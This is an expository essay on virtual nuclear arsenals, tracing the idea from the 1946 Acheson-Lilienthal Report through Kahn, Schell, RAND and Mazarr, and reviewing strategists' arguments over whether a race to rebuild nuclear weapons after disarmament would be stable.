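# Virtual nuclear arsenals, rearmament races and forces that can copy themselves

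## What a virtual arsenal is and where the idea came from

A virtual nuclear arsenal is the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons within a known time, which a state deliberately keeps in place of finished weapons. The state has some mixture of parts, plants, materials, designs and trained people, and a plan for using them to build bombs if a rival cheats on a disarmament agreement or a new threat appears. Writers on disarmament also call the idea weaponless deterrence or countervailing reconstitution. Proponents think the prospect of a matching response would discourage cheating, while critics expect every serious crisis to set off a race to rearm. The same dispute arises over any force that its owner can rebuild after losing it, including software that the owner can restore from a backup and machines that can build more machines.

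Most of the vocabulary comes from Cold War strategy. Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the likely harm to whoever commits it exceed the likely gain. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used, and a second strike is retaliation by whatever forces survive. If both sides can count on a second strike, neither gains by shooting first even when war looks close, which strategists call crisis stability. Nuclear latency is the technical ability to make nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone intends to make them. Breakout means leaving or violating a disarmament agreement by starting to build the banned weapons. Reconstitution means rebuilding a force that its owner has given up, dismantled or lost.

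Suppose that two rivals, A and B, have scrapped their weapons under a treaty, and that each would need six months, called the lead time, to build a new one. During a quarrel over a border, A secretly starts work on 1 March. B's intelligence service notices on 1 May, and B starts too. A has a bomb on 1 September and B has one on 1 November, so for two months only A is armed. If B had kept its plants and staff in better order and needed only four months, its first bomb would also have arrived on 1 September, and A would have gained no lead by breaking the treaty. If A's leaders can see this in advance, they may never start. The case for virtual arsenals depends on this deterrent effect, while the main objection is that a two-month gap might still occur and A might exploit it.

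### Plants spread among nations

The idea dates back to March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, when the US State Department published the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board of consultants who drafted it.

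*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international owner, the Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the production plants and do all research on explosives. Nations could do other research and operate safer kinds of reactor under its licence. The consultants did not trust a bare promise to renounce the bomb, and they did not think inspectors could enforce one while nations ran their own uranium mines and large reactors. One advantage was that any national uranium mine or separation plant would be illegal in itself, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove what it was for.

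The Authority's plants had to be in some country, and no international guard could hold them against that country's army. The consultants conceded this, writing that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed that the Authority's charter include a plan for locating plants and stockpiles in several nations. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, and so "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". They meant this as protection in case the Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

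In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, the former American nonproliferation envoy Christopher Ford (2010) treats this passage as the origin of the idea. That is fair as far as the logic goes, since potential weapons in several countries would deter anyone from making actual ones. But no nation in the scheme would keep a rearmament programme of its own, and the consultants wanted rearmament to be slow. They asked for plants of the least dangerous design, stockpiles as small as economics allowed, and material stored, as far as practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs. Most later proposals rely instead on rebuilding quickly.

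The plan also dealt with the delay before the other side notices a move to build bombs, a problem that later versions leave to intelligence services. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the seizure of an international plant as a clear signal of warlike intent that would leave other nations able to respond, alone or together. The consultants gave no figure for the time from seizure to first bomb, but they thought that a country starting without plants would need a programme "surely lasting many years", even if it had all the theory. The location of the plants therefore mattered a great deal to them. In a passage that other governments could also read, they reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position because it would still have plants on its own soil. Washington put a version of the scheme to the United Nations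 as the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union vetoed it, as Schell (1998) recounts in *The Gift of Time*.

### From mobilization base to weaponless deterrence

After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, few people saw much use in a plan that assumed a world without bombs. The idea that productive capacity might deter by itself survived in a narrower form. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn argued for a "Preattack Mobilization Base", meaning prepared capacity to expand the armed forces quickly before a war. He thought it might prove most valuable under an arms control agreement. He explained why in a 1984 book, in a passage Ford quotes at length. Kahn argued that a country able to respond quickly to a violation can risk signing an imperfect treaty, because a cheat will face an accelerated arms race and gain little. He was writing about military technology in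 general, and his mobilization base was meant to back up large existing forces. He did not propose it as a way to abolish nuclear weapons, and he doubted that complete disarmament could be stable.

Jonathan Schell offered the idea as a way to abolish nuclear weapons. Schell was a writer for *The New Yorker*, which serialized his book *The Abolition* before it came out in 1984. He objected that earlier disarmament plans needed something like a world government to enforce them, and no such government was in prospect. He thought that deterrence could enforce abolition instead, because "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, so if a state broke the agreement and rushed to build an arsenal, the states it threatened would build their own. This would restore the balance of terror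 that the agreement had ended, and a government that understood this would have no reason to start building.

Schell's scheme was less passive than the slogan suggests. His agreement would let states prepare extensively to manufacture nuclear arms, and would regulate those preparations so that each country stood at a defined level of readiness. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* describes his proposed sequence as a freeze on arsenals, then the abolition agreement, then strategic defences. Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, points out that a country able to stop a violator's first few missiles has longer to rearm, although the same defences would also shield a violator from punishment.

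Early readers disagreed about what Schell had proposed. Lord Zuckerman, reviewing Schell's book *The Abolition* in The New York Review of Books, found nothing in it beyond an instruction to the superpowers to "agree to agree". A reader wrote to the Review that Zuckerman had missed the point, which was that nuclear weapons could still deter after they had been abolished. McFarlane (1984), writing from the peace movement in a review also titled *The Abolition*, understood this point but disliked the plan because it kept deterrence in place.

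Schell later seems to have moved some way towards that last view. In *The Power of Abolition*, he still held that if a power like Russia broke an abolition agreement, the only real answer would be a return to nuclear arms. But he also wanted the process to continue past the last weapon with steps "below zero", ending in a law that made mere possession a crime against humanity. He did not list these steps, but if they included running down the factories, they would weaken what deterred cheating in his first version.

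### A few weapons, or a shelf of parts

When the Cold War ended, defence planners looking for a safe way to cut forces took up the idea from abolitionists. In January 1990 Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, two defence consultants, circulated an unpublished paper called "Long Shadows and Virtual Swords". They proposed that a country should develop a weapon until it was a chosen length of time from deployment and then hold it there, which they called a "virtual deployment". The country would keep small standing forces for present needs and rely on the held systems for future ones. Gold and Wagner regarded a demonstrated ability to produce a weapon as a product in its own right, since rivals would take it into account long before anyone built the weapon. Like Kahn, they were writing about armaments in general, though they noted that some countries already seemed to manage nuclear research in this way.

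The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, brought the idea back to nuclear weapons in 1993. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reported on policy exercises for the Air Force in which more than 200 officials, officers, journalists and analysts worked through four sets of scenarios involving nuclear use, in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. The discussions produced three responses to the spread of nuclear weapons. The first was to give security guarantees to governments that might want a bomb, the second was to accept proliferation and try to build stable deterrence among many nuclear powers, and the third was "virtual abolition". Participants raised this third option, but the exercises did not test whether it would work.

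Under virtual abolition, the major powers would keep a small number of weapons, under intrusive international inspection, to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands. They would also keep production capacity as a hedge against breakout. In *The Nuclear Asymptote*, a companion RAND report of the same year, Molander and Wilson wrote that the United States and the other major powers would plan for the capacity to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, in "a matter of months".

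Michael Mazarr established the term "virtual nuclear arsenals" in a 1995 article and a 1997 book he edited, *Nuclear Weapons in a Transformed World*. He proposed taking every nuclear weapon out of service by partly dismantling it, for example by removing the warhead from the missile. States would keep the warheads, missiles, guidance systems and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

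These proposals share a name and a family resemblance, but they differ in what a state has on the day the crisis begins.

| Proposal | What states keep | How fast they could rearm |
|---|---|---|
| *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946 | No weapons; internationally owned plants on several nations' soil | No figure; the drafters preferred it slow |
| Kahn, 1960 and 1984 | Existing forces, with prepared capacity to expand them | Quickly, with no fixed figure |
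| Schell, 1984 | No weapons; factories, designs and knowledge under treaty rules | At a readiness level that the treaty would define |
| Gold and Wagner, 1990 | Small standing forces, with further systems held short of deployment | After a chosen interval, which could change over time |
| RAND, 1993 | A small number of weapons, with production capacity | Many hundreds to two thousand weapons in months |
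| Mazarr, 1997 | Warheads, missiles and other parts, stored separately | A few dozen weapons in days or weeks |

Mazarr's and RAND's rearmament rates are not so far apart, although Mazarr's looks much faster. Mazarr's three dozen weapons in two weeks is 18 a week, and RAND's thousand in six months is about 38 a week. The plans differ more in how soon a state would have its first working weapon. In RAND's, the major powers already have some, so a cheat could never find one of them unarmed. In Mazarr's, states have no working weapons but could assemble one before most crises ended. In Schell's, states would have to manufacture their weapons and would be unarmed until they did.

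Mazarr's version is also the hardest to tell apart from ordinary de-alerting, which means making existing weapons slower to fire without destroying them. Ford suggests that one could see a virtual arsenal as an extreme form of de-alerting. India and Pakistan, two of the few countries close to having assembled weapons, were an example. James Woolsey, then the CIA director, said in 1993 that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, and that there was very little difference between having assembled weapons and being able to assemble them within days.

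### Capacity by policy and capacity by accident

Many countries have some ability to make nuclear weapons without ever having adopted a plan to make them. A nuclear power industry gives a country reactors, trained engineers and sometimes separated plutonium. Contributors to Mazarr's book estimated in 1997 that about 40 states had the technical ability to build a bomb, 65 states operated reactors, and 22 owned or controlled separated plutonium.

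Ford therefore distinguishes two kinds of rebuilding capacity. "Tier One" is capacity that a state maintains on purpose, as a hedge and a deterrent, while "Tier Two" is a by-product of civilian nuclear technology. Tier One requires a government to decide what it would rebuild and in what numbers, and then to pay for idle plants and keep skilled people for decades. Under Tier Two nobody has made those decisions, so the lead time is uncertain, perhaps even to the government concerned. An abolition treaty could forbid Tier One, but it could hardly forbid Tier Two without closing the nuclear power industry, and even then the knowledge would remain. A disarmed world would thus face some form of the rearmament problem whether or not anyone chose a virtual arsenal.

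The word "virtual" has been used in both senses from early on. In describing the spread of nuclear technology, Millot and colleagues called an arsenal "virtual" if a country could activate it on short notice, or within the time between the first signs of a threat and the attack. They expected more countries to acquire such arsenals and saw this as part of the danger, but elsewhere in the same study they treated virtual arsenals held by the major powers as part of the remedy.

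### Replacing what a treaty removed and what an attack destroyed

Rebuilding can serve two purposes. One is to replace weapons that a state gave up by agreement. Ford's definition of reconstitution covers this purpose both when a nuclear power enlarges an arsenal it had been cutting and when nuclear weapons return to a world that had none. American planners have used the word for the first case. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the 2001 US Nuclear Posture Review set aside stored warheads for a force that the United States could reconstitute, with deployment times from weeks to a year or more.

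The other use of a virtual arsenal is to replace forces that an enemy has destroyed, which is called regeneration in this report. Of the writers above, Kahn came closest to this idea, because he also wanted his mobilization base for fighting a war if deterrence failed, while the others were concerned with treaties.

Reconstitution and regeneration are meant to deter different acts. Reconstitution is supposed to stop a rival from starting to build weapons, because it would soon lose its lead. Both sides begin with few or no weapons, and the outcome depends on their lead times and on how soon one notices that the other is building. Regeneration is supposed to stop an armed rival from attacking, because the forces it destroyed would be rebuilt. If the rival attacks anyway, the victim has to rebuild from whatever is left, possibly under further attack, and finish before the war is decided. Regenerated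 forces can deliver a second strike if they arrive in time, but probably cannot change the result if they arrive a year later.

A virtual arsenal can look adequate for the first job but fail at the second. Ford describes "showstopper" targets, the few plants whose loss would halt the whole rebuilding effort. In a rearmament race that nobody interrupts, a single plutonium plant may be enough. But if the side that finishes first bombs that plant, the other side loses its virtual arsenal. A planner who fears this has to duplicate and scatter the plants, which also prepares for regeneration.

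Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to regeneration because they are made in factories, which an attacker can target. A force that copies itself does not depend on separate factories, since each surviving unit can make more. If the number of units doubled every week, one survivor would become more than a thousand after ten weeks, provided that the units could find enough materials and energy and that nobody destroyed them.

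## Strategic arguments over whether a rearmament race would be stable

Critics of virtual arsenals focus on the monopoly window, the period when only one side in a rearmament race has weapons. In the earlier example of two disarmed rivals, this window lasted two months, and A could use that time to stop B from finishing.

### What the first to finish might do

Kahn described the temptation to strike first in *On Thermonuclear War*, in a passage that Ford quotes. Suppose a disarmament agreement breaks down and one country gets well ahead, because it had already been cheating or because it can rearm faster. Its leaders know that the lead will not last and that a dangerous balance of terror will follow. They might then feel bound to "perform a great public service" by ending the arms race, and the surest way to end it would be to attack the opponent. The phrase is sardonic, but even a government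 with no aggressive aims, which only feared mutual terror, would have a reason to strike until its rival finished rearming.

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose ideas shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory, considered whether a rearmament race would be stable in a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". He returned to the question in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), after several former American statesmen had called for abolition. He could find nobody who had worked out what would happen if a major war broke out in a disarmed world. He pointed out that the Second World War began in a world without nuclear weapons and ended with their use, even though scientists first had to invent them. In a new war, he argued, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their nuclear weapons, and would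 rush to do the same.

Schelling described three main options for the first country to rebuild nuclear weapons. It could use them to disrupt the enemy's rebuilding while adding to its own stockpile, and demand surrender. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy stopped rebuilding and let in inspectors or saboteurs to search for laboratories, staff and hidden fissile material. Or it could try to kill the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Schelling remarked that all three would be in the interest of self-defence. Because governments would foresee these moves, he argued, a dozen or more countries would keep hair-trigger plans for rebuilding, with practice drills and lists of targets in each other's nuclear industries. He concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war."

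This is an extreme case of what Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) called the worst kind of confrontation, where each side thinks it will win if it moves first and lose if it is slow. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints the passage, which uses the mobilizations of 1914 as its example.

Schelling's own account of the nuclear age gives some reason to doubt that the winner of a rearmament race would use its weapons. He counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, and that side never used them, which he credited to a powerful taboo. But in almost all of those wars the other side was nowhere near having a bomb, so the nuclear-armed side lost nothing by waiting. The winner of a rearmament race would have only a few weeks or months to decide before losing its advantage for good.

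Mazarr had a different reason for thinking that a race would not be so dangerous. He considered it "highly unlikely" that governments would adopt a doctrine of launching weapons as they reassembled them. Ford questions this, arguing that if an attack could wreck the slower side's plants, the faster side would have a strong incentive to attack, whatever its doctrine said. He adds that advocates of de-alerting usually put little trust in doctrine. They argue that a country afraid of losing its missiles on the ground may launch them on a warning of attack even if its stated policy is to wait. Ford is right that a doctrine would be weak protection, but he establishes only that the faster side would have a motive to attack, and that motive would be much weaker if it could not be confident of destroying its rival's plants.

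Bruce Blair, an analyst of nuclear command systems and a leading advocate of de-alerting, thought that a rearmament race might become more stable as it went on. Once each side had brought some of its forces to readiness, those forces, together with inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would act as "ballast" while the rest of the rebuilding continued. The other side might not notice further steps. Blair noted that the Soviet Union had apparently raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing.

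Ford calls this an astonishing concession. If weapons on alert steady a crisis, it is hard to see why anyone should take them off alert, let alone dismantle them. The objection is a good one, although Blair could be right about the later stages of a race. The early stages, when neither side has weapons on alert, could still be as dangerous as critics fear. Blair's Soviet example also has a weakness, because a rival that cannot see preparations will not be provoked by them but will also be late in starting its own.

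In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a direct reply to Schelling, Bollfrass (2009) disputed the premise that a few bombs would give their owner such power. Bollfrass, who was working on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, borrowed the writer Ward Wilson's argument that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. Small numbers of nuclear weapons are not very good at defeating armies. He thought the major powers would have to accept this before they agreed to disarm, and that they would also have set up a way to punish a violator quickly with conventional forces.

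This is a better answer to the surrender demands than to the attack on the rebuilding effort, because three bombs might wreck three plants even if they could not defeat an army. Conventional punishment is also easier to imagine against some countries than others. Millot and his RAND colleagues, whom Ford cites, could picture a prompt military response to a state like North Korea but hardly to China or Russia. Bollfrass would say that relations among the great powers must have improved a great deal before the weapons could be eliminated. That seems likely, but the improvement might not last as long as the treaty, and rebuilding capacity is meant for that situation.

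Schelling suggested, without much confidence, that the two sides could escape a rearmament race by agreeing to rearm together. Each would build a "minimum deterrent" arsenal under the inspection procedures that had previously policed disarmament. This would directly address the fear of finishing second, but whichever side was ahead would have to give up its lead, and both would have to trust a new agreement while the old one was collapsing. The plan therefore seems most likely to work when the race is close and neither side has yet won.

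### Whether factories can deter

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought there would be little deterrence even before a rearmament race began. In an essay for Mazarr's 1997 book, he reversed Schell's slogan, writing that "factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods." He argued that only finished weapons can deter, because only they can do harm, and called factory deterrence "deterrence one step removed".

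Schell's version deliberately requires a state to build weapons before it can punish a cheat, and having a factory ready shortens the wait. Whether this is enough to deter cheating depends on how far ahead the cheat looks and on what else might happen during the wait. Sir Michael Quinlan, a former senior official in Britain's defence ministry, thought the theory relied on "a worldwide and long-sighted wisdom" that it would be imprudent to expect.

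Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009) that a world with many nuclear arsenals relies even more heavily on the same wisdom, and that a lapse there would have worse consequences. He regards the possibility of rearmament as both a danger and a source of stability. In a deep crisis, two latent nuclear states might race to rearm, but each would also know that if it rushed, others might follow. He therefore wanted inspection good enough to assure every state that no other could start rearming unseen. His comparison with present arsenals has some merit, but a lapse in a disarmed world would do less harm only if the race that followed did not end in nuclear use.

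A threat to match a rival's rearmament can be ambiguous. Schelling conceded that former nuclear powers might deter one another by making it known that they would promptly match any rearmament. But he pointed out that matching could mean hurrying to build a weapon to use against the other side's nuclear facilities. A government might announce a policy of rapid reconstitution with the aim of restoring a balance, but its rival might interpret the policy as preparation for a first strike.

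In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) asks when states would have little incentive to rearm merely out of fear that an adversary might. James Acton, a physicist by training who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, also observes that virtual abolition rests on the same "self-help" reasoning that realists normally use against disarmament, since each state would still rely on its own power for protection. In the example of A and B, B's leaders can safely wait if they are confident that they will notice A's rearmament quickly and that their own plants will survive long enough to answer it. If they doubt either, waiting is risky even when A has done nothing.

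Waltz also warned that a country could seize something small and valuable before its rivals had rebuilt their nuclear weapons, and then dare them to start a nuclear war to get it back. Cold War strategists called this the "Hamburg grab", after the West German city that Soviet troops might have taken in a quick advance. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they also worried that an aggressor could plan a war to be over before its victim finished its first bomb. Ford concedes that this is partly a general weakness of nuclear deterrence, which has never worked very well against small attacks. A virtual arsenal makes the weakness worse because its owner has no nuclear weapons to threaten with at first, and would have to rely on conventional forces until it had built some.

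Allies are in a still weaker position. The United States promises to defend countries such as Japan and its NATO partners, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence. Waltz recalled that people doubted this promise even when America had many thousands of warheads. He thought a promise to build warheads and then defend an ally with them would "find no credit abroad". The physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz disagreed in a 2010 paper that Ford discusses. They thought that states without rebuilding capacity could rely for protection on former nuclear powers that had it, and that this arrangement would be "plausible and effective".

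Sagan suggests that the United States could limit its nuclear guarantee to retaliation for nuclear attacks, and that allies worried about other threats could strengthen their conventional forces. A virtual arsenal would then have fewer threats to deter, but an ally might still have to wait for its patron to rebuild while an enemy already had the bomb. Some allies might prefer to keep their own option to build nuclear weapons. *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, published on Ford's website New Paradigms Forum, gives Japan as a case where a latent capability could be useful, since it is presumably better than either having no such capability or building the bomb outright, given the threat from China and doubts about American commitments. If many allies followed that reasoning, however, a rearmament race would have many more potential entrants.

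### Racing to be ready to race

Mazarr thought that perhaps the most serious problem with his proposal was that some countries could rebuild their arsenals faster than others. A faster country might have a strategic advantage over its rivals even before anyone had broken the treaty. Waltz expected governments to worry about this constantly. Countries could end up competing to prepare for rearmament, which Ford calls a "racing race".

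Such a race would change the weapons engineers design. Kahn gave the example of the American M-60 tank. Its turret was best cast in one piece, but only a few foundries could do that. A turret made from several pieces was slightly worse in combat, but many more foundries could produce its parts in an emergency. A government planning to rebuild nuclear weapons in a hurry would face a similar choice, and might prefer a cruder warhead that technicians could assemble quickly. It might also make and store parts in advance, which would shorten its lead time and make cheating much easier.

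Rivals would start a rearmament race from unequal positions. Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin noted in a 2010 paper that Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads, whereas the United States monitors and maintains the ones it has already built. Russia can therefore probably make far more plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, in a year than the United States can. Mazarr also feared that dictatorships might rebuild faster than democracies, where legislatures and pressure groups could delay the work. A treaty could in principle slow every country to the same pace, but Ford doubts that negotiators could manage this, since it would involve secret warhead designs, military procedures and perhaps even the conventional missiles that could attack a rival's plants. Even if they did, one successful experiment might give a country a new lead.

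He may be asking for more precision than deterrence needs. The country that rearms more slowly only has to be close enough behind, and safe enough from attack, that the faster one cannot do much with its lead. A treaty that ruled out the fastest preparations, such as stockpiling finished parts, might help even if it left large differences elsewhere.

### Plants, ports and other points of failure

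In *The Abolition*, Schell required that no first strike be able to destroy a nation's capacity to rearm. Blair set the same condition for virtual arsenals, and wanted it to hold even if inspectors had completely missed a breakout and the victim had no warning. The argument is about whether a state could meet this requirement, which hardly anyone disputes.

To eliminate a missile that is already at sea, an enemy has to destroy the missile or the submarine carrying it, and both are hard to do. Under a disarmament treaty, the submarine might instead be at a pier, the missile in a depot and the parts of its warhead in a vault. To rearm, the owner would have to reassemble the warhead, restore the missile, join the two, load them onto the submarine and get it out of port. An enemy could stop the weapon by interrupting any of these steps. Ford points out that the owner would have to defend many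 targets against an attacker who needs to hit only a few.

Schelling made the same point about de-alerting. American planners had spent about two decades making their forces less vulnerable, largely by dispersing them. They spread out the Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. Separating warheads from missiles would produce what he called a perverse kind of dispersal, because it would offer an enemy "multiple disabling points": the missile, the warhead and the road between them. The enemy might be able to attack these with saboteurs as well as bombs. Storing the warheads together would also undo the older and more useful kind of dispersal.

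The attacker might not have to win the race first. Peter Wilson of RAND and the Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov worried that conventional weapons could cripple a country's rebuilding effort. If they are right, a country with accurate conventional missiles could attack its rival's plants at the start of a crisis, while neither side had nuclear weapons. Equal lead times would then do little to protect the country with worse defences or fewer plants.

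Drell and Jeanloz thought that a state could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success by hardening its rebuilding facilities, burying them deep underground and distributing them among several sites, since tunnelling technology is widely available. Ford replies that the state would also need a way to bring together the parts that survived in separate caverns, make weapons from them, and deliver and control those weapons. Burying the plants is therefore only part of a solution, but Ford's reply doesn't rule out a system with several complete production lines, each able to work without the others. Such a system would be very expensive, and Ford suggests that only a handful of wealthy states could afford it.

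Inspection makes it harder to protect a country's capacity to rearm from attack. Under an abolition treaty, inspectors would need to know where each country keeps its plants and materials so that they could tell whether anyone had started to use them. An attacker could use the same information to choose targets. Mazarr described this as a dilemma between verification and survivability and was not sure it could be resolved. Burying sites deep underground might ease this dilemma, because knowing where a site was would not make it much easier to destroy. Burial would do less to protect the roads, ports and airfields that the finished weapons would have to use.

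The dispute over de-alerting resembles the larger argument about rearmament. Supporters of de-alerting want to give leaders more time and reduce the chance of a mistaken launch. Critics fear a race to put weapons back on alert, in which the faster side would be tempted to strike and each side would have a reason to keep a few missiles secretly ready. In a world without nuclear weapons, the race would be slower because governments would have to manufacture their arsenals first, which would give diplomats longer to intervene. But the faster side's lead might also grow, from hours in a race to re-alert to months in a race to rebuild. The slower pace could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the two sides rebuilt at similar speeds.

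It is also unclear how visible the preparations should be. Schelling recalls that Cold War strategists wanted steps to increase readiness in a crisis to be invisible, so that they would not alarm the enemy, but also so obvious that the enemy could see when nobody was taking them. On balance, the strategists preferred forces that had little left to do in a crisis, whereas a virtual arsenal leaves almost everything to be done. Its staff would also need regular drills to stay competent, and inspectors would have to distinguish a drill from the start of real rearmament. Blair, though sympathetic to the idea, expected that people without recent practice in handling warheads would have more accidents.

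### Hidden bombs and small numbers

Kahn did not believe that both sides would start with no nuclear weapons, as the arguments so far assume. He thought the incentive to cheat would be so strong that everyone would have to assume some weapons or parts were hidden, if only because each side would expect the other to be hiding some. Without a reliable way to deal with secret caches, a disarmed world would be "hopelessly unstable."

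For this reason Kahn regarded moderately large arsenals as safer than none. If a country with 1,000 weapons discovers that its rival has hidden ten, its position has hardly changed. If the country has no weapons, those ten give the rival a monopoly. Kahn thought total disarmament could tolerate no violations, while a treaty that left each side hundreds of weapons could tolerate a few. Charles Glaser, another American strategist, examined the problem in "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited" (2008). Sagan shares Schelling's worry that in a crisis states would race to rearm, and that the winner would use its weapons with less fear of retaliation.

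*Arms Races and War Initiation*, a paper on mathematical models of arms races, reaches a compatible conclusion. If security means being able to inflict painful retribution on an attacker, nearly complete disarmament is hazardous. In most of the models the paper considers, disarming to moderate levels does not make war more likely and may make it less likely. These results support deep cuts more strongly than abolition, but they depend on how security is defined. A state that relied on inspection or on help from others would reach a different conclusion.

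Schelling and Bollfrass disagreed about how much a government could hide. Schelling thought that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and that water at the bottom of a well would shield it from radiation detectors, so a government hiding it would have little to fear except a whistle-blower. Bollfrass replied that only the United States and Russia could conceivably conceal what they needed to stay close to a weapon. Those are also the two countries whose cheating would matter most.

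Even if inspectors found a violation, other governments might not act on it. Glaser, although a critic of disarmament, argued that the major powers would be more willing to stop violations in a disarmed world, and Sagan adopts his argument. Today some leaders tolerate a new nuclear state because they trust large existing arsenals to deter it. Without those arsenals, the major powers would take even small violations seriously. David Kay, an experienced weapons inspector, drew the opposite conclusion in Mazarr's book. He argued that governments have often avoided finding violations because a finding would force them to make unpleasant choices, and he cited the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. He feared that the more drastic the required response, the harder officials would try not to see any reason for it.

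Both effects could be real. An obvious bomb programme might provoke the firm response that Sagan expects, while a few suspicious purchases might produce the evasions that Kay describes. The second case matters more to a cheat, because a state that rearms slowly and ambiguously can get through most of its lead time before anyone else starts.

### Missile defences

Missile defences could help against a secret cache or during a short monopoly. A cheat would probably have a small, untested force, and Schell wanted it to face large, well-tested defences that other countries had deployed openly. Keith Payne, a defence analyst who has long supported missile defence, added that defences could protect the plants where the victim was rebuilding. Ford made a similar case for the Bush administration in 2007. He thought the extra time defences would provide was valuable because the response to the Iranian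 and North Korean programmes had been painfully slow.

A cheat's missile defences would work best while its victim's new arsenal was still small. If the cheat could shoot down ten missiles, and its victim could rebuild only ten in the first few months, those missiles would do very little to deter it. Michael Brown, another contributor to Mazarr's book, and others thought that a treaty might have to ban defences for this reason. Harald Müller, a German scholar of disarmament, proposed instead that each country's defences be kept substantially smaller than the combined missile force that the rest of the world could muster against it. This limit would deter a cheat only if it expected the other countries both to rebuild and to act together.

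Defences would be most useful if every country except the cheat had them, but nobody can know in advance which country will cheat. Defences would also raise the cost of a virtual arsenal, because a planner who expects to face them has to prepare for a larger force, with more plants, people and delivery systems kept in reserve. Payne himself acknowledged that uneven defences could make an abolition treaty much harder to reach.

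### More than two countries

Schell thought a nuclear balance without weapons would be less complicated than the Cold War balance. Ford thinks it would be more complicated, because many countries would have to consider how quickly each of the others could rebuild, alone or in combination. A country that shortens its lead time to keep up with one rival also shortens it against everyone else. Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, warned that such preparations could spread through mutual fear, until one country starting to rearm led to "wildfire" proliferation.

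The risk of a worldwide rearmament race might also make the threat of reconstitution less believable. Wilson asked what American president would reopen the weapons plants, except in the most extreme emergency, if doing so would set off nuclear programmes around the world. A government that expected this hesitation would be less afraid to cheat. The two criticisms partly conflict, though, because governments that hesitate to restart production are less likely to start a race by accident.

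Much of the spread of weapons capability would come from civilian nuclear power. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, warned in 2006 of another 20 or 30 states that could develop nuclear weapons in a very short time. George Perkovich and Acton argued in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008) that abolition might be impossible unless governments could agree on how to regulate the most sensitive parts of the industry. Sagan proposes that countries without nuclear weapons accept international control of enrichment and reprocessing, which produce material for bombs as well as fuel. He considers this part of their own duty to help bring about disarmament. International control would lengthen the time many countries need to build a bomb and reduce the number that could join a race.

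Drell and Jeanloz were somewhat encouraged by the treaty that bans biological weapons, because states agreed to prohibit the military use of a technology that is spread all over the world. Ford is less impressed, because the treaty has no system of verification or enforcement and some members have secretly kept weapons programmes. The treaty shows that governments can ban a weapon without first eliminating the underlying technology, but not that they would rely on such a ban for their survival.

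Wilson suggested another way to limit the number of states in a rearmament race, by reserving deliberate rebuilding programmes for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. This would simplify the balance but preserve the privilege that most other countries want disarmament to end. Perkovich and Acton reported that some disarmament activists dislike virtual arsenals for that reason.

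Müller objected to permanent virtual arsenals, even ones that were open to everyone. He argued that they would encourage people to think nuclear war was possible at any time. They would also sustain institutions, which he called "arsenal-keepers", with an interest in preventing the final abolition of the capability they looked after. He would accept virtual arsenals only as a stage on the way to "a more genuine zero". Schelling has a similar fear of a permanently nervous world, but he would rather keep some finished weapons, while Müller wants states to give up their preparations too. Even then, the knowledge and much of the civilian industry would remain, so states might still race to rearm, though from a slower start.

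### States that want the bomb for another reason

Nearly all of these arguments assume that governments want nuclear weapons to deter other nuclear weapons. Ford thinks the literature has paid too little attention to other motives. A weak country might want a bomb because it fears a neighbour's army. Another might want to deter chemical or biological attack, to intimidate other countries in its region, or to gain the prestige of a nuclear power.

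The threat to rebuild nuclear weapons in response is a weak deterrent against a country that expects to lose a conventional war. Such a country would prefer a nuclear monopoly, but it would settle for a balance of terror in which its neighbour no longer dares to invade, and it can still get that if everyone else rearms.

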